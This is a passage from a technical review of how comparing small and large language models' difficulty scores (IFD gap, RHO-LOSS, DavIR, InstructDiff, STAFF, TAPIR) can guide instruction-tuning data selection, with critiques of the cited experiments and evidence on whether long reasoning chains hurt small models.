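These findings suggest that most of what makes data useful is the same for small and large models, at least in pretraining and below a billion parameters. For instruction tuning, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between the results of a 1.5B and a 7B model trained on the same selected subsets. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) finds that preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one, are usually easy for large models if they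 are easy for small ones. The smallest models may be exceptions. The models that did worse with complex examples in Star-Agents had 14 and 70 million parameters, close to the size at which Khaddaj's correlations started to fail.

Some apparent disagreement between model sizes comes from the training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 pretraining datasets with a 125M model and with a carefully tuned 1B model. When the small model was trained at a standard learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, the two rankings differed greatly. When it was trained at a very small learning rate, their correlation exceeded 0.95. A measure that requires training, such as the learning percentage, could have the same problem, but the IFD score doesn't if it is computed without further training the model.

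### What remains after subtraction

The IFD gap subtracts one of these highly correlated scores from the other, which removes most of what they share. To see what is left, write the large model's score as a straight-line prediction from the small model's score plus a residual r, the part the line doesn't predict:

IFD_large = a + b · IFD_small + r

Then

IFD gap = IFD_small − IFD_large = (1 − b) · IFD_small − a − r

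The constant a is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect their order. If b is well below 1, ranking by the gap partly repeats the ranking by the small model's score. If b is close to 1, the order depends almost entirely on r. A strongly negative r means that the large model scores the example lower than expected from the small model's score, as with the multiplication problem that only the large model can do.

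If the two scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ, the best-fitting b equals ρ, and the residual accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance of the gap. Li's correlations range from 0.68 to 0.89, which puts the residual's share at roughly 84% to 95%, so the gap mostly measures where the two models disagree about difficulty. These percentages are approximate because the published figures are rank correlations.

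Star-Agents assumes that examples score lower under a stronger model, but IFD scores stay on a similar scale across models, so many gaps may be negative.

Plain perplexity behaves as Star-Agents expects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Curriculum*, compared a weak and a strong model on pretraining text, using

(PPL_weak − PPL_strong) / PPL_weak

The strong model had higher perplexity than the weak model on less than 0.01% of the samples. The IFD score divides perplexity with the instruction by perplexity without it, which cancels much of the strong model's general advantage. The remaining difference may reflect the effect of the instruction, as the score intends, but it is much smaller, so random variation can more easily obscure it.

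Subtracting one model's score from the other's also makes noise a larger share of the variance. Suppose each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is noise that is independent between the models, and the scores have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the gap is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Noise contributes 0.2 of that, so it makes up half of the gap's variance, compared with a tenth of each score's. At a correlation of 0.89, it would make up about nine tenths. So the more closely two models agree, the less reliable the gap between their scores is, unless the scores are very precise.

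"Noise" here means that a score would have changed if the model's developers had pretrained it again with different random starting values, or if someone had worded the instruction slightly differently. Fu's team saw a large change from replacing "average" with "mean". A given model computes the same score every time, so one published copy doesn't show how large such variation is.

### Is the disagreement useful?

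In *Superfiltering*, LLaMA2-7B did better when trained on data it had selected itself than on data GPT-2 had selected, which would not happen if the residual were only noise. LLaMA2-7B's selections had winning scores of about 1.3 against the full dataset at all three budgets, while GPT-2's had between 1.10 and 1.19. In direct comparisons, GPT-2's selections scored 0.85, 0.76 and 0.93 against LLaMA2-7B's, though they took 8 minutes to compute instead of 161.

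GPT-Neo's difficulty ranking is much closer to LLaMA2-7B's than GPT-2's is, yet the selections made with GPT-Neo and GPT-2 both scored about 1.15, averaged over the three budgets. If GPT-2 were just a less precise measure of the same general difficulty, GPT-Neo should have made better selections. This suggests that LLaMA2-7B's score contains something specific to LLaMA2-7B, but the results probably come from single training runs judged by GPT-4 alone. LLaMA2-7B's top group also contained more essays, posts and especially lists than GPT-2's, so GPT-4 may have rewarded a difference in form.

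*BLADE* (2026) found a larger effect with a method that selects individual tokens. Llama2-7B reached an average accuracy of 43.8 with its own selection, 37.2 with a 1.1B model's selection, and 32.3 with random data. The 1.1B model's selection gave a little over two fifths of the gain over random data that Llama2-7B's own selection gave. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that the small model may misclassify "hard but learnable" samples as noise, an error the difficulty gap is supposed to prevent.

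Other results suggest that a model's family can matter as much as its size. *SPICE* (2026) reports that Qwen2-7B did worse with data chosen by LLaMA2-7B, a model of about the same size, than with its own choices. Proxies of 0.5B and 7B, however, worked well for targets of 70B and more from their own families. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen3-4B into a 1.5B model and found that it chose data for the original better than the ready-made Qwen3-1.7B did (*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*). An exception appears in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), where selections by Llama 3.2 3B beat those by the larger Llama 2 7B on three of five tasks.

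This means the residual difficulty gap between models from two families could mostly reflect differences in their pretraining data. For instance, an example about cricket might look learnable because the large model's pretraining data included more text about cricket.

These results are also hard to apply to the gap because nearly all of them test whether a smaller model can choose data for a larger target model, whereas in Star-Agents the target is the smaller model. Even if a model benefits from using its own score, that doesn't imply it would benefit from subtracting a larger model's score.

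### How much of it is noise?

*Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difficulty scores for image classifiers vary by chance. The researchers trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and computed several difficulty scores in each run. Even with scores averaged over five runs, the typical image's rank shifted by 3% to 10% of the dataset's size when they repeated the ranking with five other runs. The hardest images generally varied the most. A difficulty gap computed from one small and one large model lacks even this averaging.

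Some of the variation came from network design, which changed the difficulty of many images by more than chance would explain. For most scores, eight images were enough to tell which of two designs a network had. However, the strength of these effects was only weakly related to the difference in size between networks, and difficulty also differed between many networks of similar size. A difference in difficulty between two models can therefore be reproducible without having much to do with one model being more capable.

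In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) came closer than anyone else has to separating chance from real differences between small and large language models. They used BERT, an older language model typically fine-tuned to classify text. They pretrained ten copies at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times per task. Two copies of the same size that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning gave different answers on about 8% of the items in a test of logical inference, though their overall accuracies were almost equal. One large copy did better than one base-size copy on 7% of items and worse on 4.5%, but most of those differences could be chance.

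To find the real differences, Zhong's team averaged each item's accuracy over the copies of each size and subtracted one average from the other. For comparison, they did the same with two mixed groups of copies, each half small and half large. Differences between the mixed groups come only from chance, so any excess in the first comparison must be real. They concluded that the largest BERT was truly worse than the smallest on at least 4% of the inference items, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher.

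When accuracy on an item improved from the smallest to the medium model size, it tended to improve again from medium to large. Among items with similar accuracy at the medium size, the correlations between the two gains were all positive, from 0.03 to 0.33. So part of a larger model's advantage on an item comes from the item itself and persists across model sizes, but the relationship is weak even after averaging over 50 fine-tuned models per size.

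The items on which the large model did much worse than the small one were more often mislabeled. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, one of the researchers judged 10% of these items to be mislabeled, compared with 1% of the other items. This supports selecting data by the gap, because a rule that prefers examples the large model handles better would avoid some of the mislabeled items.

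### An experiment to tell learnability from noise

The residual measures learnability only if it is reproducible and if training on examples with a strongly negative residual helps the small model more than training on other examples that look equally hard.

For the first test, one would pretrain several small and several large models on the same text, changing only the random seed. Half of them would give one estimate of each example's residual, and the other half would give a second. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, the residual is noise. The halves must not share any models, because a shared model's quirks would appear in both estimates and make them look consistent.

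Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test for plain perplexity and report strong correlations between the gaps from different pairs of models. But they describe models of only three sizes (100M, 700M and 1.3B), and any two pairs drawn from three models share a model, so the correlations overstate how reproducible the gap is.

A reproducible residual could still come from a popular misconception or a passage that only the large model has memorized. The second test would therefore train the small model on different sets of examples and compare the results. One set would have strongly negative residuals. Another would have residuals near 0 but match the first on small-model IFD scores, response lengths and task types. A third, chosen by the gap between two small models that differ only in their seed, would show how well the procedure works when neither model is more capable. If the first set gave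 clearly better results on tasks with checkable answers, the large model would be adding information about what the small one can learn.

Zhang's team tested whether the gap is useful by reordering pretraining data rather than selecting from it. A 1.3B model given more of the high-gap text late in training averaged 54.7 on five tests, compared with 53.5 for a random order and 53.8 for the reverse order. These differences fit the learnability reading but are small. Reordering the data also changed the order of its sources, because high-gap text came mainly from Wikipedia and general web pages, and low-gap text from scientific papers and code.

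Nobody seems to have run either test on the IFD gap. The first need not take much compute, since Zhong's method could detect real differences with only two pretrained models of each size.

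## How else have two models been compared to find learnable examples?

Several other methods compare two models to find learnable examples, and some of their experiments include the controls that Star-Agents lacks. The cleanest evidence comes from image classification.

### RHO-LOSS

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, introduced reducible holdout loss selection, or RHO-LOSS. It scores an example by

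reducible loss = loss of the model in training − loss of a reference model

The reference model has trained only on held-out data, which the team set aside from the same source as the training data. If the model in training already predicts an example well, its loss is low and the score can't be high. If the label is wrong, nothing in the held-out data helps to predict it, so both models have a high loss and the difference between them, which is the score, is small. Very unusual examples also score low, because the held-out data contains few others like them. An example scores high only if the model in training gets it wrong and similar data would help the model get it right.

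The formula comes from a more direct goal, which is to pick the example that would most improve predictions on the held-out data. Training on every candidate to find out would take far too long, but Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. Let y be the candidate's label and H the held-out labels, with everything conditional on the inputs and on what the model has learned so far:

log P(H | y) − log P(H) = log P(y | H) − log P(y)

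The left side measures how much training on the candidate would help the model predict the held-out data. The right side measures how much training on the held-out data would help it predict the candidate, which takes only two losses to compute. Both sides are the pointwise mutual information between the candidate and the held-out data, like the one between an instruction and its response.

In practice the reference model is usually small and trains on the held-out data alone. With all such approximations, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with that of the most faithful version the team could run, but the method still worked well. At each training step, it draws a large random batch, scores each example and trains on the top tenth. Because scoring continues during training, an example's score falls once the model has learned it, which can't happen when scores are computed only once,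 before training.

Mindermann's team also tested each half of the formula alone. The table gives final test accuracy in percent. Clothing-1M is a set of a million web photos, many mislabeled, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photos.

| Data | Highest loss for the model in training | Lowest loss for the reference model | Random | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 60 | 87 | 91 |
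| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomized | 28 | 62 | 85 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomized | 4 | 43 | 50 | 60 |
| Clothing-1M | 65 | 48 | 70 | 72 |

Choosing the hardest examples works on clean data but fails badly when some labels are wrong. Choosing the examples that are easiest for the reference model avoids wrong labels, but it keeps selecting examples the model being trained has already learned. Selecting by the difference between the two models' losses works better than either method and better than random selection.

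The reference model didn't have to be stronger than the target. It reached only 62% accuracy on Clothing-1M, and in other tests a network with 21 times fewer parameters than the target worked at least as well as one of equal size. A weak reference model may even have an advantage, because if a small network can learn to predict an example from similar data, a larger one presumably can too. A low loss from a much larger model, as in the IFD gap, shows only that some model can predict the example.

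RHO-LOSS saves training steps more reliably than it saves computation. Scoring ten candidates for each one used takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step, so the method has to cut the number of steps more than fourfold to save computation overall. It cut them about fifteenfold on Clothing-1M, but only about 2.6-fold on the cleaner image set CINIC-10. Mindermann's team points out that extra machines can do the scoring in parallel. *No Train No Gain* (2023) retested the method on language-model pretraining and, in its main results, counted the scoring of each batch against the compute budget but not the computation for the reference model. Even so, the gains disappeared at a fixed budget.

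### What the IFD gap subtracts

If the reference model is the large model, reducible loss is one part of the IFD gap. With the perplexity version of the score, each model's log IFD is L(A | Q) − L(A). Subtracting the large model's from the small model's and regrouping gives

log IFD_small − log IFD_large = reducible loss − head start

where

reducible loss = L_small(A | Q) − L_large(A | Q)

head start = L_small(A) − L_large(A)

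The head start is how much better the large model predicts the response when neither model sees the instruction. The result is d from the earlier formula for the gap, so the gap is positive exactly when the reducible loss exceeds the head start.

The invented losses below show what this subtraction does. Each pair of numbers gives the loss with the instruction and then without it.

| Response | Small model | Large model | Reducible loss | Head start | d |
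|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product of two eight-digit numbers | 2.2, 2.3 | 0.1, 2.3 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| An old poem that only the large model has memorized | 3.0, 3.2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| A paragraph on tax law, paired with a question about breakfast | 2.6, 2.5 | 1.8, 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A worked solution that begins by restating its problem | 1.0, 1.3 | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

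Both measures select the multiplication example. Subtracting the head start works better for the poem and the mismatched tax paragraph. Reducible loss alone would rank the poem first, although the small model would learn little from it beyond the poem itself. The tax paragraph would also look useful, but only because the large model is better at predicting legal prose.

The worked solution restates the problem, so the large model can follow its reasoning without the instruction. The small model follows it less well with or without the instruction. The subtraction removes this entire difference between the models, although following such steps may be just what the small model should learn. The loss could be considerable for responses with a long chain of thought, since most of their tokens depend more on earlier steps than on the instruction.

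Instruction tuning lowers only the loss on the response given the instruction, and reducible loss is computed from that loss. Reducible loss also takes half as many forward passes as the IFD gap and has fewer sources of noise.

### Reducible loss in instruction tuning

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *DavIR*, applied reducible loss to instruction tuning. Their reference model is the target model itself after training on the whole dataset. Plain reducible loss did poorly, partly because it depended heavily on length, with a rank correlation of 0.75 in size for Gemma-2B on Alpaca. Dividing by the base model's loss reduced this to 0.30:

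DavIR score = (L_base − L_ref) / L_base

DavIR divides the drop in loss by the starting loss, so, like the original IFD formula, it measures a share of the loss instead of an amount. Gemma-2B reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 20.2% when trained on 6,000 Alpaca examples selected by DavIR, compared with 15.8% for plain reducible loss, 16.1% for random selection and 18.3% for the full dataset. One drawback of the division is that an example whose loss falls from 0.2 to 0.05 scores higher than one whose loss falls from 3.0 to 1.5, even though the model hardly needed the first.

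DavIR also reports what may be the closest published test of a larger reference model. It compares LLaMA-7B trained on 8,000 selected examples with LLaMA-7B trained on all of Alpaca-GPT4, using a winning score where 1 is a tie. The score was 1.125 when the reference model was a tuned copy of LLaMA-7B and 1.01 when it was LLaMA-13B tuned on the same data, so the larger reference model removed nearly all of the benefit. When the 13B model supplied both losses, the score fell to 0.825. These are probably single runs, and they test reducible loss rather than the IFD gap, but they count against the assumption that a stronger model's loss shows what a weaker one can learn.

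The method also failed to find a useful subset of the math problems in GSM8K. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose with the number of training problems. The team suspects that the model was too weak at math to learn enough from fewer problems, or that loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned to reason.

### InstructDiff

*InstructDiff* likewise compares the target model with a tuned copy of itself, but the copy trains on only a random tenth of the data. For each example, the method computes two changes:

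ΔNLL = L_tuned − L_base

ΔH = H_base − H_tuned

H is the average entropy over the response's tokens. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, regardless of which one follows. The method drops the 10% of examples with the highest ΔNLL and the 10% with the lowest, then keeps the remaining examples with the lowest ΔH. In math, tuning made the model less certain on these examples, while in general instruction following it made the model only slightly more certain on most of them. The paper suggests that reasoning benefits from keeping several solution paths open, but does not settle the mechanism.

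In later rounds, a model trained on the previous selection can replace the tuned copy. The table shows average test scores after selecting 10% of the examples (20% for code) from pools of 10,000. The target model was Qwen2.5-7B for math and LLaMA3-8B for the rest. "Best entropy rule" means selecting by the base model's entropy alone, from whichever end of the ranking worked better.

| Selection | Math | General | Medical | Code |
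|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 27.1 | 4.9 | 53.1 | 43.0 |
| Random | 25.8 | 3.8 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
| IFD | 22.0 | 6.5 | 44.6 | 37.1 |
| Best entropy rule | 29.8 | 7.0 | 57.0 | 42.7 |
| InstructDiff, one round | 27.9 | 6.0 | 53.3 | 39.7 |
| InstructDiff, headline result | 31.6 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 45.1 |

The headline results beat training on all the data in every domain. In math, five different random tenths of the data gave average scores between 29.8 and 31.8, so the gain there doesn't depend on which tenth was drawn. The headline figures come from the second round for math and general instructions, and from the third for medicine and code. The paper's chart shows the math score falling to 27.0 in a third round, although its text describes steady gains. If test scores were used to decide when to stop, the headline results are somewhat inflated.

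After one round, InstructDiff did worse in all four domains than the best rule using one model's entropy. That comparison favors the simpler rule because it assumes one already knows whether to choose low-entropy or high-entropy examples. Low entropy worked best for math, general instructions and code, while high entropy worked best for medicine. InstructDiff uses the same rule in every domain, which may be its real advantage. The evidence that comparing two models finds better examples than using one model's entropy depends on the later rounds.

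The filter removes examples at both extremes of ΔNLL, which is hard to reconcile with RHO-LOSS. A very low ΔNLL means that tuning greatly reduced the loss, so the filter discards the examples with the highest reducible loss. The paper calls these examples redundant, but RHO-LOSS would choose them first. Short responses may explain part of the conflict, because a loss averaged over one or two words can vary widely, and the two rejected examples in the paper have the responses "Late" and "a palindrome". The tuned copy has also trained on a tenth of the pool, and its loss will have dropped most on examples it has already seen.

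Removing the filter lowered the scores by 1.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the domain. Using the filter without the entropy ranking gave about the same results as training on everything. The filter therefore seems to help mainly by keeping bad examples out of the ranking.

The target model was not always the best one for selecting its training examples. In a single round, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.8 in math when trained on examples selected with Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 27.9 for examples selected with Qwen2.5-7B itself and about 26 for those selected with two LLaMA models. The selection score compares the 14B model with its own tuned copy, so it doesn't measure the difference in ability between the 14B and 7B models.

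### STAFF

*STAFF* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares two models on groups of examples rather than on each example. Like *Superfiltering*, it uses a small model to score data for a larger target model, but it then checks the scores on the target.

1. Fine-tune a small model from the target's family on the whole dataset.
2. Score each example by the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly the example would change the small model's parameters.
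3. Divide the range of scores into 50 equal regions.
4. Have the target model score ten random examples from each region, and divide its total by the small model's total for the same ten.
5. Multiply each region's share of the selection budget by this ratio, and fill it with random examples from the region.

STAFF gives more of the budget to regions that are harder for the target model than expected from the small model's scores. This is the reverse of selecting by the IFD gap, because STAFF trains the larger model. Averaging over ten examples should also make the comparison less noisy than a gap computed on one.

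Zhang's team tested what the target's check adds by training Gemma-7B with and without it, on three tasks at five data budgets. They used Rouge-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer, on a scale of 100. The check improved the score in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the average gain over all 15 was 0.4 points. Its largest effect was on Kazakh–English translation with 10% of the data, where it raised the score from 54.0 to 55.9. Random selection scored 53.7 there, so selecting with the small model's scores alone was only 0.3 points better than random.

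Replacing Gemma-2B with a LLaMA-style model of 160 million parameters lowered scores by 1.2 points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the replacement's different pretraining data, but it is also less than a tenth of the size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model family from that of size.

### Comparing answers

Two methods compare what the models write. In *CodecLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a strong model writes an instruction, and both it and the target model answer. The strong model then grades the two answers on a ten-point scale, seeing them in both orders. If the grades differ by more than 3, the instruction and the better answer go into the training data. Otherwise the strong model makes the instruction more complex and tries again, up to four times. More than 70% of the examples came from the first round, so most of the useful instructions for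 LLaMA-7B needed no added complexity.

When the team tested this filter separately, it raised the share of answers that tied with or beat Gemini-Pro's from 77.5% to 79.8%. The published percentages match counts out of 218 test instructions, so the gain is five instructions. That is too few to show that the filter works, particularly with ChatGPT as the judge.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Instruction-following Abilities of Large Language Models with Task-aware Curriculum Planning*, call their method TAPIR. They first train the student on the whole dataset and then have it answer every instruction. A judge grades its answer and the teacher's from 1 to 10, and the method keeps an instruction if the teacher's grade is more than 2 points higher. (The printed formula subtracts the grades the other way round, which would select the instructions the student answers better.)

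DavIR selects examples on which training greatly reduced the loss. TAPIR does almost the opposite, selecting examples the student still answers badly after training on them. Such an example may need more practice, or it may be beyond the student. Unlike the Autodata experiments on legal questions, neither TAPIR nor CodecLM checks whether the weaker model could plausibly learn to answer.

LLaMA2-7B scored 6.23 on MT-Bench when trained on 11,000 selected Alpaca instructions, and 5.07 when trained on all 52,000. But the selected instructions had new responses from ChatGPT, while the full dataset had its original responses from text-davinci-003. Yue and colleagues don't report a score for 11,000 randomly selected instructions with ChatGPT responses, so ChatGPT's better responses could account for the whole difference.

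### Cost, reference models and noise

| Method | Second model | Work needed to select | Protection against bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFD gap | A larger model | Four passes per example | Limited, so Star-Agents adds a judge |
| RHO-LOSS | A model trained on held-out data | Training the reference model, then scoring throughout training | High loss for the reference model |
| DavIR | The target, tuned on all the data | A full training run and two passes per example | Weak, because the reference model has seen the response |
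| InstructDiff | The target, tuned on a tenth of the data | A short training run and two passes per example | Drops the extremes |
| STAFF | A smaller model of the same family | Tuning the small model, plus a brief check on the target | None specific to wrong responses |
| CodecLM | A stronger model | Two answers and two gradings per attempt | The strong model's grades |
| TAPIR | A stronger teacher | A full training run, plus answers and grades for every instruction | The judge's grades |

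DavIR and TAPIR can't save computation the first time, since each begins by training on everything. They are worthwhile only if the final model is better or if several models can use the selection. InstructDiff with one round took 166 minutes on 100,000 math examples, compared with 421 for full training. For Gemma-7B on the translation data, STAFF took 3.5 hours to select examples, while two established methods that first tune the target model took 8.9 and 11.8 hours. Writing and grading answers generally takes far more computation per example than computing losses, but it is the only approach here that can score a good answer highly when it differs from the one in the dataset.

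RHO-LOSS can detect a wrong label because its reference model was not trained on that label. A reference model that was trained on the example may have memorized the wrong label, and its low loss then makes the example look learnable. This can happen even without fine-tuning on the dataset. Alpaca has been public since 2023, so a recent large model may well have been pretrained on its responses, and the model's IFD scores would then partly measure memorization.

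## Do very complex examples make small models worse?

Choosing examples that suit a model's ability makes sense only if harder ones are wasteful or harmful. Early evidence mostly suggested that more complex examples helped. The most controlled test was *Tree-Instruct* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which took 1,000 random examples from Alpaca-GPT4 and had GPT-4 rewrite each instruction. GPT-4 drew up a tree of the instruction's meaning, added a set number of nouns or verbs to it, and turned the tree back into a sentence. After ten additions, an instruction to curb air pollutants also covered altitudes, factories, vehicles, monitoring equipment and the enforcement of regulations.

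GPT-4 wrote a new response to each rewritten instruction, and the team trained LLaMA2 on each version of the data. The win rates below are against text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training data | Total tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original examples | 186,000 | 46.0 | 4.74 |
| The same with 3 additions | 386,000 | 59.5 | 6.10 |
| The same with 6 additions | 547,000 | 66.4 | 6.27 |
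| The same with 10 additions | 609,000 | 72.7 | 6.43 |
| The same, deepened with WizardLM's prompt | 557,000 | 64.2 | |
| 4,000 original examples | 757,000 | 55.9 | |

Each increase in complexity raised both scores. The amount of text can't explain the whole gain, because the model trained on the 4,000 original examples scored 17 points lower than the one trained on the 1,000 most complex examples, even though the original examples contain more tokens in total. But that comparison doesn't control for the length of each example, which grew from an average of 186 tokens to 609. A model trained on the shorter examples presumably learns to answer briefly. Neither test corrected for answer length, so GPT-4's tendency to rate longer answers higher may account for part of the gain.

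Zhao's team also tried training on the three levels of complexity in different orders. Going from easy to hard gave a win rate of 71.0%, hard to easy gave 65.1%, and a random mixture gave 62.6%. Training on the hardest level alone still did best, so training on the easier versions first didn't help. The ranking would also make sense if the model mostly copied the style of the last examples it saw.

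None of this concerns small models, because even the smallest LLaMA2 has 7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also left open whether the gains would level off with even more complexity and whether the method would work for math and coding.

### Alpaca and Evol-Instruct on tiny models

In the Star-Agents paper, Zhou and colleagues found that WizardLM's Evol-Instruct examples worked worse than Alpaca's for models with 14 and 70 million parameters, but better for Pythia-1B. Taken at face value, these results mean that complex examples start to help somewhere between 70 million and 1 billion parameters.

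The result for the two tiny models appears only in a chart, and complexity isn't the only difference between the datasets. Evol-Instruct has a third more examples, so the same number of epochs means a third more training. It also includes new instructions on rarer topics. Its responses are probably longer, as they were in Tree-Instruct, and a tiny model may become incoherent in a long response even when the instruction is simple.

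The scores of such small models are also hard to interpret. Before instruction tuning, Pythia-1B averaged 1.40 in GPT-4's grading, where the lowest grade is 1. A model less than a tenth of that size would probably still score close to 1 after tuning. If the chart uses the same tests, both sets of answers it compares may be mostly failures.

### Long and short solutions to the same problems

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) provides much more detailed evidence. The team, which is not the one that introduced the IFD score, studied chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In a short chain, the model goes straight to the solution, while in a long one it tries alternatives, backtracks and checks its work.

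The training data came from 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long chains of thought for them, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size, wrote short ones. A second comparison used a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In each comparison, the team kept only the problems that both teachers solved. They then trained ten already instruction-tuned student models for two epochs. The scores are averages over five math tests.

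| Student | Long chains | Short chains | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
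| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five student models with up to 3B parameters did better after training on short chains, and all five larger ones did better after training on long chains. The team call this the small model learnability gap. It is clearest for the 1.5B model, which solved 52.3% of the 5,000 MATH test problems after training on short chains and 41.6% after training on long ones. The evidence is weaker at 3B, where the Llama model's gap is only 0.6 points. The Qwen model's gap is 3.1 points, but 1.3 of those come from two problems on AIME, a 30-problem competition test that counts as much in the average as MATH does.

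The evidence that large teachers hurt small students is weak at every small size. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 3.5 points lower with the large teacher, but 2.5 of those points come from five problems on AMC, another short competition test. When the team repeated the comparison with teachers from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, the effect on students under 2B parameters ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.1. The large teacher's advantage with bigger students is unsurprising, since the small teacher has only 3B parameters and was weaker than most of those students.

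A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce more useful training solutions. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that training on QwQ-32B's solutions gave better results than training on DeepSeek-R1's, by 1.9% on code and 2.6% on math, although DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model on most of the tests compared.

The student's training matters as well as its size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, lost much less from long chains than the general 1.5B model did, and it gained more from the large teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that small models struggle partly because they know too little about the subject. They also found larger gaps for small models that had only been pretrained.

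Within each comparison, these experiments vary the responses but train every student on the same problems. The filter had already removed the hardest problems, which at least one teacher got wrong. The results therefore show that a small model may learn more from a short solution than from a long one, not that it should avoid difficult problems. They support Star-Agents better than the chart that motivated it does, because Star-Agents also keeps the instructions and chooses among responses.

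### Mixing long and short chains

As a remedy, Li's team proposed Mix Distillation, which combines the two kinds of data. Trained on 20% long chains and 80% short ones, Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short chains alone and 40.3 for long chains alone. Llama-3.2-3B scored 35.1, compared with 33.1 and 32.5. Taking 20% of the solutions from the large teacher instead worked about as well. Training on the mixture of long and short chains led to answers averaging 1,249 tokens, compared with 576 for short chains alone and 3,385 for long chains alone.

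However, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase found a flaw in the comparison (*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, 2026). The original code used batches ten times as large for the mixtures but the same number of epochs, so students trained on the mixtures received a tenth as many parameter updates. When Kajitsuka's team used the same batch size for every dataset, a 7B student trained on the large teacher's solutions alone did as well as one trained on the mixture, or better.

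They tested only the mixture of large and small teachers, and only with a 7B model, for which the large teacher was already better. A mixture of long and short chains might still help a 3B model. But the published gain of 2.5 points over short chains can't be credited to the mixture until someone repeats the comparison with the same number of updates for each.

*MI-Distillation* (2026) also takes a middle course. It blends a long-reasoning model with a short-answer model to produce solutions of intermediate style, then scores them with the student to find ones that are both informative and learnable. It reports that small students consistently do better with this method than with earlier ones.

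### Worse than other data, or worse than no training?

Li's team compared students only after training, so their results could not show whether training helped. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the experiments and also tested each student before training. They used the original code and data, now 5,383 problems for comparing long and short chains and 4,539 for comparing teachers. In most cases training lowered the score, with either kind of data. The table above therefore mostly shows which data lowered scores less in models that could already solve many of these problems.

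Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, found much the same in small students. For each of three pairs of models, they made six teachers by averaging the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions. The students were one 0.5B model and two 1B models, each trained on between 1,015 and 2,261 MATH problems. In 41 of the 54 teacher-student combinations, the student scored lower than it had before training. This happened even with the pure short-answer teachers, in six of nine combinations.

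Training on shorter solutions raised scores, but mostly because fewer answers ran into the length limit. Among the answers that finished, accuracy usually fell as the training solutions got shorter. This second comparison is biased toward long solutions, because models trained on them finish fewer answers, and mostly on the easier problems. Still, much of the damage at this size seems to come from unfinished answers rather than worse reasoning in the finished ones.

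To see what happens when training is useful, Kajitsuka and colleagues picked 15 hard reasoning tasks from BBH on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points. They also let each student train on everything its teacher had solved. Long chains now did slightly better than short ones, averaging 69.1 to 68.1 across students from 0.5B to 7B. Training consistently helped on ten of the tasks, and only two of those favored short chains for the smallest students but not for larger ones.

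The pattern appeared more often with large and small teachers, on eight of eleven tasks, though the averages were nearly equal. Each task has only about 100 test questions and most results come from single runs, so the averages are more reliable than the counts.

Results varied widely across three further tasks, on which the teachers' lead was a little under 30 points. With at most 150 training examples, the 0.5B student's accuracy on multistep arithmetic rose from 27% to 83% with long chains and to 62% with short ones. On counting objects, the same student's accuracy fell from 48% to 26% with long chains and to 43% with short ones. A 7B student's accuracy on counting fell even more, from 82% to 40% with long chains and to 53% with short ones.

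### Does more data remove the harm?

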